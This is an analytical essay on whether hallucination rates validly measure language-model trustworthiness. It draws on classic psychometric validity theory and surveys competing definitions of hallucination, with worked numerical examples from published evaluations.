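# Hallucination rate as a measure of trustworthiness: problems of construct validity

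## How a hallucination rate becomes a claim about trustworthiness

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. Some of that text is false, or unsupported by the document it is meant to summarise, but reads as fluently as the rest. For example, a model may cite a court ruling with a plausible name and date that no court ever issued, or give a drug dose that appears in no manual. Researchers use the term "hallucination" to mean, roughly, false or unsupported output presented as fact, though some count only departures from a source text and others count any false statement.

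A hallucination rate is the share of a model's outputs in a particular test that are labeled as hallucinations. To calculate it, an evaluator chooses a set of questions or tasks, collects the model's responses, labels each response (or each claim within it) as hallucinated or not, and divides the number of hallucinations by a total. The evaluator has choices at every step. The questions may be trivia or requests for medical advice. The labels may come from a person with reference answers or from a judge, a second language model that grades the first. The total may include all the questions or only those the model tried to answer.

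OpenAI's explanatory article *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Response | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No specific answer (abstention) | 52% | 1% |
| Right answer | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong answer | 26% | 75% |

OpenAI treats the bottom row as the hallucination rate, which here is an overall error rate, calculated as wrong answers divided by all questions. The older model, o4-mini, is very slightly more accurate, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would have a small reason to prefer it, even though it gave wrong answers to three in four questions. That is a good argument for publishing the hallucination rate too. Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm, also reports accuracy and hallucination rate separately for its factual-knowledge test, AA-Omniscience.

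The two models in the table differ by 49 percentage points in wrong answers, 51 in abstentions and 2 in right answers. Nearly all of the difference in their hallucination rates therefore comes from how often each one declined to answer.

### From a lower rate to a more dependable model

In May 2026 OpenAI replaced the default model in ChatGPT. The announcement, *GPT-5.5 Instant*, describes the new model as "more dependable" and cites internal evaluations as evidence. On high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance, the model produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI also reports that inaccurate claims fell by 37.3% on especially difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

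"Dependable" means that users can rely on an answer, but the 52.5% figure comes from counting labelled claims in a company's own test. It is also a relative reduction, so it doesn't show how often either model hallucinates. A fall from 20 hallucinated claims per hundred to 9.5 is a 52.5% reduction, and so is a fall from 2 to 0.95. A lawyer might reasonably treat those two improved models very differently. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), a news report on the release, warns that lower hallucination rates can also create a problem, since users may trust the answers more while the model can still get things wrong.

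Other documents also connect hallucination to trustworthiness, with varying caution. HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* ranks models by their "hallucination control" and says that "AI trustworthiness" will require better control of both factual errors and departures from a source. This makes hallucination control a condition of trustworthiness, which is a weaker claim than treating it as a measure. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, an October 2025 safety document about sensitive conversations, reports that the SimpleQA hallucination rate rose slightly, from 0.49 for the August version of GPT-5 to 0.52 for the October version. Reporting the rate in a safety document encourages readers to take it as evidence about safety.

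Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, describe this as common in the field. They argue that benchmarks turn a limited technical performance into public evidence of something larger, such as "reasoning" or "safety", and that the laboratories with the best scores gain public and institutional trust as well as prestige.

It is still reasonable to treat a low hallucination rate as some evidence of trustworthiness, since anyone choosing between two otherwise identical assistants would take the one that makes fewer things up. But it is unclear how much we can infer about trustworthiness from the rate. Psychologists have worked on similar questions for seventy years, because they also use tests to measure things that nobody can observe directly.

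### Constructs and the laws around them

The idea of construct validity came from an American Psychological Association committee that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what a publisher should investigate before releasing a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains the reasoning behind it. Some tests are used only for prediction. An employer might give applicants a block test because the scores predict something the employer cares about, even if skill with blocks is irrelevant to the employer. Other tests are samples, such as a spelling test that draws from a universe of words, and the tester defends them by showing that the sample is fair. Testers need construct validity when they have neither an adequate criterion to predict nor an agreed universe to sample, and want to interpret the score as a measure of some underlying quality.

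A hallucination rate can fall on either side of that line. To find out only how often a model errs on short trivia questions, it is enough to define the full set of questions and test the model on a sample of them. Trustworthiness is a construct, an attribute that people must infer from its signs, so reading the same rate as a measure of trustworthiness requires more evidence.

Cronbach and Meehl illustrate the change with an example. Suppose that scores on test X correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an examination. If X is used only to predict sweating, the correlation needs no explanation. Once somebody says that X measures proneness to anxiety, it makes sense to consider other explanations, such as that X measures academic ambition. Other correlations then become relevant. X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of "tenseness",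 .68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. This is evidence against the ambition theory, which predicted otherwise.

Such an argument depends on a nomological network, a system of laws that link constructs to one another and to things people can observe. The construct gets its meaning from its place in the system. People first judged temperature by touch. They came to accept the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with touch, gave different observers the same reading and made other regularities tidier (samples of one material melt at nearly the same reading), and later because the kinetic theory of gases explained why mercury expands. By then the thermometer was a better measure of temperature than touch. A new measure may therefore end up better than the judgement people first checked it against, but only after a great many of its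 connections in the network have been confirmed.

Applied to trustworthiness, this approach would require a developer to write down, before looking at the results, falsifiable predictions about how the hallucination rate relates to other outcomes. Cronbach and Meehl were critical of anything less, writing that "rationalization is not construct validation." If the hallucination rate measures trustworthiness, then models with lower rates should also, for example, express less confidence when they are wrong, invent fewer references in long documents, and leave fewer errors in the finished work of people who rely on them.

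They also saw what happens when people use one word for different things. If one psychologist means only open assault by "aggressiveness" and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. The meaning of "trustworthy" varies at least as much. A developer may mean that a model seldom states falsehoods, while a hospital may also require that it never leaves out a warning. A customer who rejects the developer's account of trustworthiness cannot rely on the developer's validation and has to validate the measure again.

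Two further points from the 1955 paper apply to language models. First, if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as their test score, the test still measures something worthwhile, but if only the score rises, the test is a poor measure of intellect. Developers routinely coach models, and a fall in the hallucination rate after training on similar questions raises the same doubt about whether the rate measures trustworthiness. Second, validity is a matter of degree, and an investigator can sometimes put bounds on it. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a supposed creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation shows that at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with a task that does require creativity, a tentative lower bound on the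 relevant share is 36%, which puts the true share between 36% and 84%. An evaluator with hallucination rates for several dozen models could attempt the same calculation using, for instance, answer length in place of arithmetic.

### Agreement with the right things, and only with those

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned part of this programme into a procedure. They argued that every test combines a trait with a method of measuring it. A score on an honesty questionnaire reflects honesty, if all goes well, but also how the respondent handles questionnaires. To separate the two, an investigator has to measure several traits by several methods and set out all the correlations in one table.

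Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods meant to measure the same trait. Discriminant evidence is the lack of strong agreement between measures meant for different traits. Campbell and Fiske ask that the correlation between two methods of measuring one trait be clearly above zero. It should also exceed the correlations between measures of different traits, whether or not the measures share a method. The pattern of correlations among the traits should be similar across methods.

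The data that they collected mostly failed these requirements. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of honesty correlated .74 with their ratings of courtesy, but only .12 with honesty as scored by a word-association test. The honesty ratings therefore mainly reflected something common to classmates' ratings, whatever the trait being rated. A well-known test of social intelligence failed for a different reason. Its parts correlated with parts of a general mental test at least as strongly as with each other, which left little reason to think that social intelligence was a separate trait.

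A matrix for hallucination might combine three attributes (the tendency to state falsehoods, the amount of knowledge, and the reluctance to answer) with three methods (short questions with reference answers, long answers checked claim by claim, and errors that professionals find in work they have done with the model). That gives nine measures and, across a set of models, 36 correlations between them. If the short-question rate correlated with reluctance to answer the same questions, but hardly at all with falsehoods in long answers, it would have the same problem as the classmates' ratings. OpenAI's two SimpleQA results suggest this could happen, though two models are far too few for a correlation.

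The two figures for GPT-5.5 Instant are modest convergent evidence, since errors fell both on the high-stakes prompts and on the conversations that users had flagged. But both figures come from one company, which limits their independence. Campbell and Fiske treat independence as a matter of degree, with agreement between very similar methods counting as reliability and agreement between very different ones as validity. The most impressive number on the Artificial Analysis page is the correlation of 0.991, across 86 models, between net scores on the public and private questions of AA-Omniscience. By that standard, it is evidence of reliability. It is strong evidence that the choice of questions within the test hardly matters, but it doesn't show whether a quite different way of checking a model would give a similar ranking.

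### Two ways for a score to go wrong

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, brought the various kinds of evidence together under a single concept of validity. He defined validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on a score. In his view, validity is a property of the score's meaning, not of the test. He named two main threats to validity, both present to some extent in every assessment.

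Construct underrepresentation means that a test misses important parts of the construct. A test made of short questions with one correct answer contains no long documents, no requests that rest on a false assumption, and no cases where an omission causes harm. If trustworthiness includes a model's behaviour in those situations, the test's hallucination rate underrepresents it, however carefully the evaluator counts hallucinations.

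Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. Answer length is a likely source. According to its announcement, GPT-5.5 Instant also gives more concise answers. If the 52.5% reduction is in the number of hallucinated claims, as the wording suggests, and not in the share of claims that were hallucinated, then shorter answers could explain part of it. A model that makes half as many claims with the same accuracy makes half as many false ones. Users may well prefer the shorter answers, but each claim in them would be as likely to be false as before.

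Messick lists the tendency to guess among the usual sources of irrelevant variance. Guessing is noise in a test of knowledge, because two pupils who know equally much should get equal marks however willing they are to guess, but a readiness to guess may be part of what an evaluator of trustworthiness wants to detect. OpenAI takes that position, citing its own rules for model behaviour, under which expressing uncertainty is better than making a confident statement that may be wrong. Messick himself called the boundary between relevant and irrelevant variance "tricky and contentious". Skill in explaining mathematics, for example, is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but relevant to a test of the broader "mathematical power" that American curriculum standards describe. Campbell and Fiske had similarly remarked that one tester treats response habits as a nuisance and another treats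 them as a trait. The 51-point difference in abstention between OpenAI's two models is therefore contamination if the construct is knowledge and a good part of the signal if the construct is willingness to admit ignorance, and nobody can tell which it is from the scores alone.

The unified account has six aspects, and they translate into fairly practical checks on a hallucination rate:

- Content: whether the prompts cover the work for which people rely on the model.
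- Substantive: whether the model's errors come about in the way that the evaluator supposes.
- Structural: whether the scoring rule fits the construct. A plain count gives an invented drug dose the same weight as a wrong birth year.
- Generalizability: whether the score would survive other tasks, other occasions and other labellers.
- External: whether the score is related to other measures as the theory predicts.
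- Consequential: what happens when people act on the score.

The last aspect has drawn the most argument, and the warning from Axios falls under it. If people check answers less often because they have read about a low rate, they may end up with more undetected errors than before. For Messick, such an outcome counts against the score's validity only when it arises from a defect in the measurement, such as a part of the construct that the test missed. It would be a validity problem if readers checked less because the word "dependable" implied more than the test covered, but a policy problem if the score was sound and they simply grew careless.

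### Validity as an argument, and the case against

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, put the theory in its easiest form to apply. To validate an interpretation of a score, an evaluator first writes out the intended claims and every inference and assumption connecting them to the responses, then checks whether that argument is complete, coherent and plausible. The argument usually goes from scoring the responses to generalizing over other items of the same kind, then to extrapolating beyond the test, and finally to a decision. Similarly, according to the validity chapter of the professional testing standards, APA's *Validity*, people evaluate the interpretation of scores for a proposed use, and each intended interpretation needs its own validation.

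Kane also holds that more ambitious claims need more support, as the GPT-5.5 Instant case illustrates. Saying that the model produced fewer hallucinated claims in this test requires only correct labels and correct counting. Saying that it would do so on fresh prompts of the same sort also requires a fair sample. Saying that it is more dependable requires an account of dependability. Saying that a reader may act on its legal advice without checking requires evidence about legal work, readers and the consequences of mistakes. The more ambitious claims are the useful ones, as Kane concedes, which is why people keep making them. He adds that validating an interpretation does not validate a use that rests on it. A modest interpretation can also remain valid when a bad use of it fails.

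A group of Dutch psychometricians thinks this whole development was a mistake. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. *Validity and Truth*, by Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, puts the same idea as a truth condition, under which a test is valid for an attribute if and only if it is true that its scores measure that attribute. On this view validity is a fact about the world, and evidence can make people more or less confident of that fact but doesn't change it.

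The disagreement affects what researchers should study. Borsboom and colleagues want them to study the process by which the attribute affects the scores, rather than how the attribute relates to other attributes. For example, larger language models might have lower hallucination rates, more satisfied users and better scores on everything else, all because they are larger. The hallucination rate would then have the correlations expected of a measure of trustworthiness without measuring trustworthiness. To satisfy the causal definition, researchers would have to find a property that varies between models and trace how it produces false claims and, through them, the labels.

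This is conceivable for a narrow attribute. A tendency to answer under uncertainty, for example, might correspond to something inside the model that researchers could find and alter. Trustworthiness is a much worse candidate, because whether a person is justified in relying on a system depends partly on what they are using it for. The same model may be good enough for drafting letters but not for setting drug doses, so no single internal quantity is likely to vary with whether relying on the model is justified. If Borsboom and colleagues are right about validity, the statement "this rate measures trustworthiness" is probably false as it stands, and a developer could at best make a true statement about a narrower attribute.

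### Validity theory comes to AI tests

In 2025 and 2026 several researchers carried this debate over to machine learning. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares the three positions and sides with the oldest, the nomological network. He argues that the causal account is too demanding, because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning or morality as an inner attribute. Research into the inner workings of models has so far identified mechanisms for narrow things, such as a particular place, a famous bridge or addition. Messick and Kane's approach has the opposite weakness, because it focuses on what people infer from a score and offers little help in working out what the construct is. Freiesleben concludes that a network fills that gap, so researchers should draw it up before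 they build the benchmark.

Freiesleben takes up Borsboom's objection that few if any psychological terms have ever had a network rich enough to fix their meaning. He answers that psychologists could not easily put the same people through hundreds of tests, whereas running one more benchmark on the same model is easy. This is a fair reply about the supply of data, but it helps less with trustworthiness than with reasoning. For reasoning, Freiesleben can borrow an established theory of human abilities, with its expected links to memory and processing speed. A developer who wants to make claims about trustworthiness must first say which links would count.

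Branford and Kraft point to a 2025 proposal by Wallach and colleagues that addresses this missing step. It separates the background concept, the loose range of things people mean by a word, from a systematised concept, one explicit definition chosen for a purpose. The measuring instrument and its measurements come after that, and an evaluator can check the instrument only against the systematised concept. In the announcement of GPT-5.5 Instant, "dependable" is a background concept, and the figures for hallucinated claims are measurements.

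Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, prefer the argument-based approach and see no need to choose sides for good. In their view, an account on which scores must correspond to a real attribute concerns what there is to measure, and Kane's account concerns how anyone could be justified in believing the result. They put the structure in one line:

M(F) ∧ A → I

Without added assumptions, measurements of models hardly ever support the inference that somebody wants to draw. An evaluator should define the inference, specify the conditions under which it would hold, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports.

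Even the least ambitious inference, from the test items to other items like them, has conditions. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the error that an evaluator observes for a model f on n test items as

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ scores the gap between the model's response to item xᵢ and the reference yᵢ. Let ℓ be 1 for a hallucination and 0 for anything else, and the formula gives the hallucination rate over all questions. What people want to know is the expected error R(f), the average over the whole population of items from which the test came. The observed figure is a good estimate of it if the items are independent of the model (so that it did not train on them), if they are independent draws from one distribution, and if there are enough of them. The authors allow that weaker versions of these conditions sometimes suffice.

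The two versions of GPT-5, with rates of 0.49 and 0.52, illustrate the size condition. With 1,000 questions for each version, and treating the two runs as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 0.022. The gap of 0.03 is then only 1.3 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap that large quite often. With 4,000 questions each, the standard error falls to about 0.011, and the same gap is unlikely to arise by chance.

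Few benchmark papers include that calculation. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced a language-model benchmark, selected from 46,114 papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine expert reviewers coded the papers for what each set out to measure, the tasks and metric it used, and the claims it made. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

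The review's findings on definitions are more mixed than its most quoted figure suggests. Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they wanted to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the phenomenon had many possible definitions or no clear one. So about 41% of the benchmarks rested on a stated and widely agreed definition. Bean and colleagues note that benchmarks for alignment, the study of whether models behave as people intend, often have contested targets such as "harmlessness". Trustworthiness is a concept of the same kind. Of all the papers, 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity, 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

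These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement beyond chance averaged .524 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so another team might have arrived at somewhat different numbers. The sample consists of conference papers that are not specifically about hallucination, and it leaves out the internal evaluations behind a product launch. Even so, it would be optimistic to assume that a given hallucination rate comes with the evidence a psychologist would ask for. The eight recommendations of Bean and colleagues begin, as the theorists do, with defining the phenomenon, measuring only that phenomenon, and selecting a representative set of tasks.

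### The inference in five premises

Inferring "this model is trustworthy" from "this model has a low hallucination rate" requires at least five premises when the argument is written out as Kane proposes, and all of them must hold. If each independently had a 90% chance of being true, there would be only a 59% chance that all five were true. A failure late in the chain does less damage than one near the start. If the first premise fails, there is no rate to interpret, but if the fourth fails, a developer can still make the useful claim that the model makes fewer false statements on questions of a certain kind.

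1. **The labels pick out hallucinations.** The people or judges who mark the responses apply a definite standard and apply it correctly. Otherwise the rate partly reflects the habits of the labeller.

2. **The fraction sums up a stable tendency.** The number would come out much the same with other questions of the kind and on other days, and it does not depend mainly on the choice of denominator or on how often the model declines to answer.

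3. **True or false is the right thing to score.** Little that matters is lost when an evaluator reduces a response to one of two marks, whatever the size of the error, the confidence of the wording, or the importance of what the answer left out.

4. **That tendency covers trustworthiness.** A low propensity to state falsehoods either is what people mean by trustworthiness or goes along with the rest of it closely enough to stand in for it. Here the lack of an agreed network hurts most, and Borsboom's question, whether there is any such attribute for the scores to measure, is hardest to avoid.

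5. **The result holds in real use.** What was true of the test prompts stays true for the lawyer, the patient or the programmer who asks something the evaluator never thought of, and who may check the answer less carefully after reading that the rate was low.

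## What counts as a hallucination

Researchers have not settled on a standard for labeling a response as a hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which proposes a rating scale for users of language models, cites a 2024 review by Maleki and colleagues that compared definitions across fourteen bibliographic databases and found no consistent usage.

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed with the technology. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers studying automatic summarization then applied it to statements that the original document did not support, even if they were true. Once people began to ask chatbots questions without supplying a document, there was often no source to compare the answers with, and many researchers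 now use the word for any fluent but false statement.

Some recent definitions combine the old meaning with the new one. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes hallucination as "unfaithful information that is not fully grounded or verifiable", which leads to actions at odds with observable facts. But a statement can be unfaithful to a document and still be true, so a grader using this definition would have to decide which part to apply.

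### Four answers to one question

Suppose that somebody asks a model who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and that the grader's reference text says only that Jane Austen did. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, use a similar example to explain types of hallucination. The model might give any of these answers:

- "Jane Austen."
- "Jane Austen, who finished a first draft in 1797."
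- "Charles Dickens."
- "I'm not sure, but it may have been Charles Dickens."

The table shows which of them count as hallucinations under seven definitions, assuming that the model was given no document and that its training data named Austen as the author and included the date of the draft.

| What counts as a hallucination | Austen | Austen, with the true date | Dickens, stated flatly | Dickens, hedged |
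|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any output except the one correct output | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anything the reference does not support (unfaithful) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only what contradicts the reference (intrinsic) | No | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Only what goes beyond the reference without contradicting it (extrinsic) | No | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Anything contrary to fact | No | No | Yes | Yes |
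| Anything inconsistent with the training data or the input | No | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Confident error | No | No | Yes | No |

Most of the disagreement is about the true date and the hedge. If a model gave each of the four answers once, its hallucination rate would be 25% counting only confident errors, 50% counting everything contrary to fact, and 75% counting everything the reference does not support. The "unclear" entries depend on whether the grader ignores "I'm not sure" and treats the rest as an ordinary claim. OpenAI's SimpleQA figures in the previous section have the same problem, because graders must classify each response as a right answer, a wrong answer or an abstention, and a hedged guess doesn't quite fit any of these.

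The definition in the top row comes from a mathematical argument that hallucination is inevitable, summarised in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025). The argument assumes that every input has exactly one correct output, and that a model hallucinates if its output is incorrect for any input. Under that definition, "I don't know" is a hallucination unless it is the correct output. The proof therefore shows that no model can always give the correct output, but not that every model must make confident errors, because a program that always answered "I don't know" would make none.

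### Unfaithful to a source

Summarization gives the clearest example of a definition of hallucination that does not depend on truth. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, used 500 BBC news articles, each with a one-sentence summary by the journalist and four by different computer systems. Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 summaries and marked any words that the article did not support. They accepted paraphrases and reasonable inferences.

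By this standard, 76.9% of the journalists' summaries contained a hallucination, compared with 73.1% for the best of the four systems. This does not show that the system was more trustworthy than the BBC, because the journalists had written their summaries as introductions to the articles and included background facts, such as a year or a first name, that the articles did not repeat.

The definition mattered much less for the computer systems. When the annotators checked the systems' hallucinated summaries against Wikipedia and web searches, over 90% of the additions from outside the article were wrong. For the systems of 2020, then, unfaithful additions were nearly always false, which was far from true for writers who knew their subject. If newer models are more like the journalists in this respect, a rate based on faithfulness will increasingly penalise them for adding correct information.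 Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept hallucinations that were factually correct and improved the summary, though they noted that researchers disagreed on this.

Researchers often divide unfaithful output into intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, but the meanings of these terms have also shifted. For Maynez and colleagues, an intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document. They classed one system's phrase "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" as intrinsic, where the article mentioned Khan and the election for mayor but did not say whether he had held the office. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gave what became the standard wording, in which intrinsic output contradicts the source and extrinsic output is neither supported nor contradicted by it. By that definition, the phrase about Khan would probably be extrinsic. Cossio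 uses "extrinsic" for output inconsistent with the training data or with reality, so the true date in the Austen example would not be a hallucination. A reader who sees an "extrinsic hallucination rate" therefore needs to check which definition the evaluator used.

### Hallucination without falsehood, and falsehood without hallucination

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue in *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests, that hallucination and factuality differ and need different tests. Factuality is agreement with the world, so testing it requires an outside authority on what is true. They define hallucination as inconsistency with what the model had access to, either in its training data or in the user's input. They keep "intrinsic" for conflict with the input and redefine "extrinsic" as conflict with the training data.

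In one example from Bang and colleagues, a user asks a model in December 2024 when the latest Summer Olympics took place. The model, whose training data ended in September 2023, describes the Tokyo Games of 2021. The answer is false, since Paris had hosted the Games that summer, but Bang and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. In another example, a user supplies a document saying that the 2024 Games took place on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers "Paris", which is true but contradicts the input, so it counts as an intrinsic hallucination. In a third example, a model describes the collection of a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, which does not exist. This is an extrinsic hallucination, because nothing in the training data could have supported the description.

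The distinction is useful to a developer because the remedies differ. More recent data or a web search would correct the Tokyo answer. For the bookstore, the model needs to detect that it lacks information and abstain. Abstention reduces hallucination without adding knowledge, so a developer who tracked only a combined error rate could not tell which problem had improved.

The distinction is less useful to somebody deciding whether to rely on a model. If a user books a trip based on an outdated answer, it doesn't help that the answer was once correct. Bang and colleagues also exempt any statement that some part of the training data supports, so a model that repeats a popular myth from the web does not count as hallucinating. Under their definition, a model could have a very low hallucination rate and still be wrong about many things, which makes the rate weaker evidence of trustworthiness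 than most readers would expect from the name.

The definition is also hard to apply, since developers seldom publish their training data. Bang and colleagues get around this by assuming that most advanced models were trained on Wikipedia. Their short-answer test uses 5,000 new questions generated from Wikipedia pages. Among the questions a model attempts, incorrect or unverifiable answers count as hallucinations. In practice this is close to a factuality test with Wikipedia as the authority. Their test with made-up names is closer to the definition. Its questions are about invented things, such as an animal called "Penapis lusitanica", and any description of the animal counts as a hallucination, so the evaluator doesn't need to know what was in the training data.

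### Confident error and expressed uncertainty

None of these definitions gives much weight to how a model words its answer. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, think this is a mistake and want researchers to reserve "hallucination" for confident errors, meaning errors in responses that do not explicitly express uncertainty. Older definitions often required a hallucination to be plausible, but that excludes little now that models are fluent nearly all the time. The wording matters because "I'm not sure" gives the reader a reason to check the answer, which a flat "Charles Dickens" does not. Kim and colleagues put abstentions and hedged guesses in a separate category, expressed uncertainty.

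To find out how common their definition is, they audited 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title, published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. They sorted the papers' definitions into four groups:

| Definition in the paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any factual error, however confident | 36 | 40% |
| Confident or plausible error | 32 | 35% |
| Output unfaithful to a source | 19 | 21% |
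| Output that contradicts itself | 4 | 4% |

The groups are rough. Kim and colleagues put HalluLens under "any factual error", which fits how its short-answer test counts errors but not the argument behind the test, and none of the four definitions includes training data. Other auditors might also have disagreed about what makes an error merely "plausible". Still, no definition had a majority, and only a large number of misclassified papers would change that.

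They also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers before showing them the new categories. Of these, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 said that their own work had done so. The sample is small and self-selected, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap is large enough to be informative because the same people answered both questions.

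### Asking the same question again

Kim and colleagues then divide errors further by asking each question again in different ways. They change the phrasing, the instruction (for example, "Output only the answer") and the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. None of the changes adds a hint. If the model's answer to the original prompt was wrong, the question gets one of three labels:

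- **Semantic illusion:** at least one version of the question produces the correct answer.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no version produces the correct answer, and at least one produces an abstention or a hedged answer.
- **Confabulation:** every version produces a wrong answer with no sign of uncertainty.

"Semantic illusion" comes from psychology. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark readily answer "two", although they know that it was Noah's ark. "Confabulation" is a clinical term for false accounts that fill gaps in memory. Applied to models, a semantic illusion is meant to involve knowledge that the model has but failed to use, while a confabulation probably involves knowledge that it lacks or cannot reach. Kim and colleagues count both as hallucinations.

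They labelled the questions twice. The first time, all the instructions simply asked for an answer. The second time, they added an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. With ten paraphrases of each question, the wrongly answered questions divided as follows:

| Label | Without the invitation | With the invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 0.62 | 0.64 |
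| Confabulation | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Expressed uncertainty | 0.02 | 0.32 |

Most of the confabulations became expressions of uncertainty once the models were allowed to admit ignorance. This is encouraging because it suggests that the models had some usable sign that they lacked the answer. The share of these errors labelled as hallucinations therefore fell from 98% to 68%.

That fall doesn't necessarily mean that users would receive fewer confident errors. The test labels questions rather than individual answers, and a single "I don't know" in reply to any version of a question moves it out of the confabulation group. The model may have answered the original prompt with a flat "Charles Dickens" both times, so a user who doesn't add the invitation would get the same confident error as before. The rule can also count a question as a hallucination when the original answer was properly hedged.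 If a model first says that it is not sure but the author may have been Dickens, and then answers "Jane Austen" to a paraphrase, the question is labelled a semantic illusion, which counts as a hallucination. The re-asking test therefore doesn't quite measure confident error as Kim and colleagues define it. It is better for diagnosing what a model can do with a question than for counting the misleading answers that users receive.

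Lucky guesses can also look like knowledge that the model had but failed to use. Ten paraphrases, three instructions and five randomness settings make 150 attempts at each question. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success by guessing, the model would get at least one right, and so appear to have the knowledge, on 78% of questions. The results suggest that guessing is not the whole explanation, since the models answered between 13% and 17% of the paraphrases correctly for the typical semantic illusion. But some questions probably got this label through lucky guesses.

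The labels matter for hallucination detectors, programs that score how likely an answer is to be a hallucination. Many look for signs of uncertainty, for instance by sampling several answers and checking whether they agree. Kim and colleagues ran seven uncertainty-based detectors and found that the average score was highest for expressed uncertainty, which they do not count as hallucination. Without the invitation, expressed uncertainty scored 0.61, confabulations 0.54 and semantic illusions 0.43. With the invitation, expressed uncertainty scored 0.57 and the other two 0.42 each, and the detectors missed half of the remaining confabulations. The model asserts these answers even when it has permission not to, so they are arguably the ones that a user most needs a detector to catch.

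The detectors' scores varied widely, with standard deviations of about 0.2 to 0.3, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence. Still, the general pattern is what one would expect from detectors that respond to uncertainty. A developer who tested such a detector on a mixture of flat and hedged errors could report good results mainly because it detected the hedges.

These results come from two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, answering short factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA with no documents or web search. Leading commercial models have far more factual knowledge and much more training in when to abstain, so the shares could be quite different for them. The experiment also did not cover summaries or long reports, where one response may contain a flat error, a hedged error and a true but unsupported claim. The claim that a simple invitation removes most confabulations depends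 on these numbers, but the distinction between flat and hedged errors does not.

### One strict definition or several

The main argument for a single definition is that it would make results comparable. Liu and colleagues ask what it means for a technique to "reduce hallucinations by 40%" if each research group counts something different, and whether anyone should expect the improvement to carry over to another task. Kim and colleagues would define hallucination as confident error everywhere. This definition is short, and it picks out the errors that readers are least likely to check.

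Defining a hallucination as an incorrect claim stated without hedging has two problems as a universal standard. It leaves "incorrect" undefined, so it doesn't settle whether a summary should be checked against its source document or against the facts. It also exempts every hedged error, so a developer could reach a hallucination rate of zero by training a model to begin each answer with "I'm not sure, but", without making the model more accurate or helping users see which answers to doubt.

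Liu and colleagues propose a common form instead of a common standard. An evaluator must specify a reference world (what counts as true), a view (which information the model could see) and a conflict policy (which source wins when sources disagree). Given an input x, a reference world W and a policy P, an output y contains a hallucination if and only if

∃ c ∈ C(y) such that T(x, c) = false

where C(y) is the set of claims in the output and T marks each claim as true, false or unknown according to W and P. For example, a passage might say that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. A model that replies to a question about his address by saying that he is fictional and has none is hallucinating if the passage is the only authority, and is right if the real world takes precedence.

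The true date in the Austen example is "unknown" if the reference text is the only authority, and unknown claims do not count as hallucinations. Most of the journalists' additions would not count either, unless the evaluator stipulated that anything missing from the article was false. Liu and colleagues leave hedges to separate rules. They would assess "70% likely to be Dickens", but "may have been Dickens" falls outside their definition because nothing could show it to be false.

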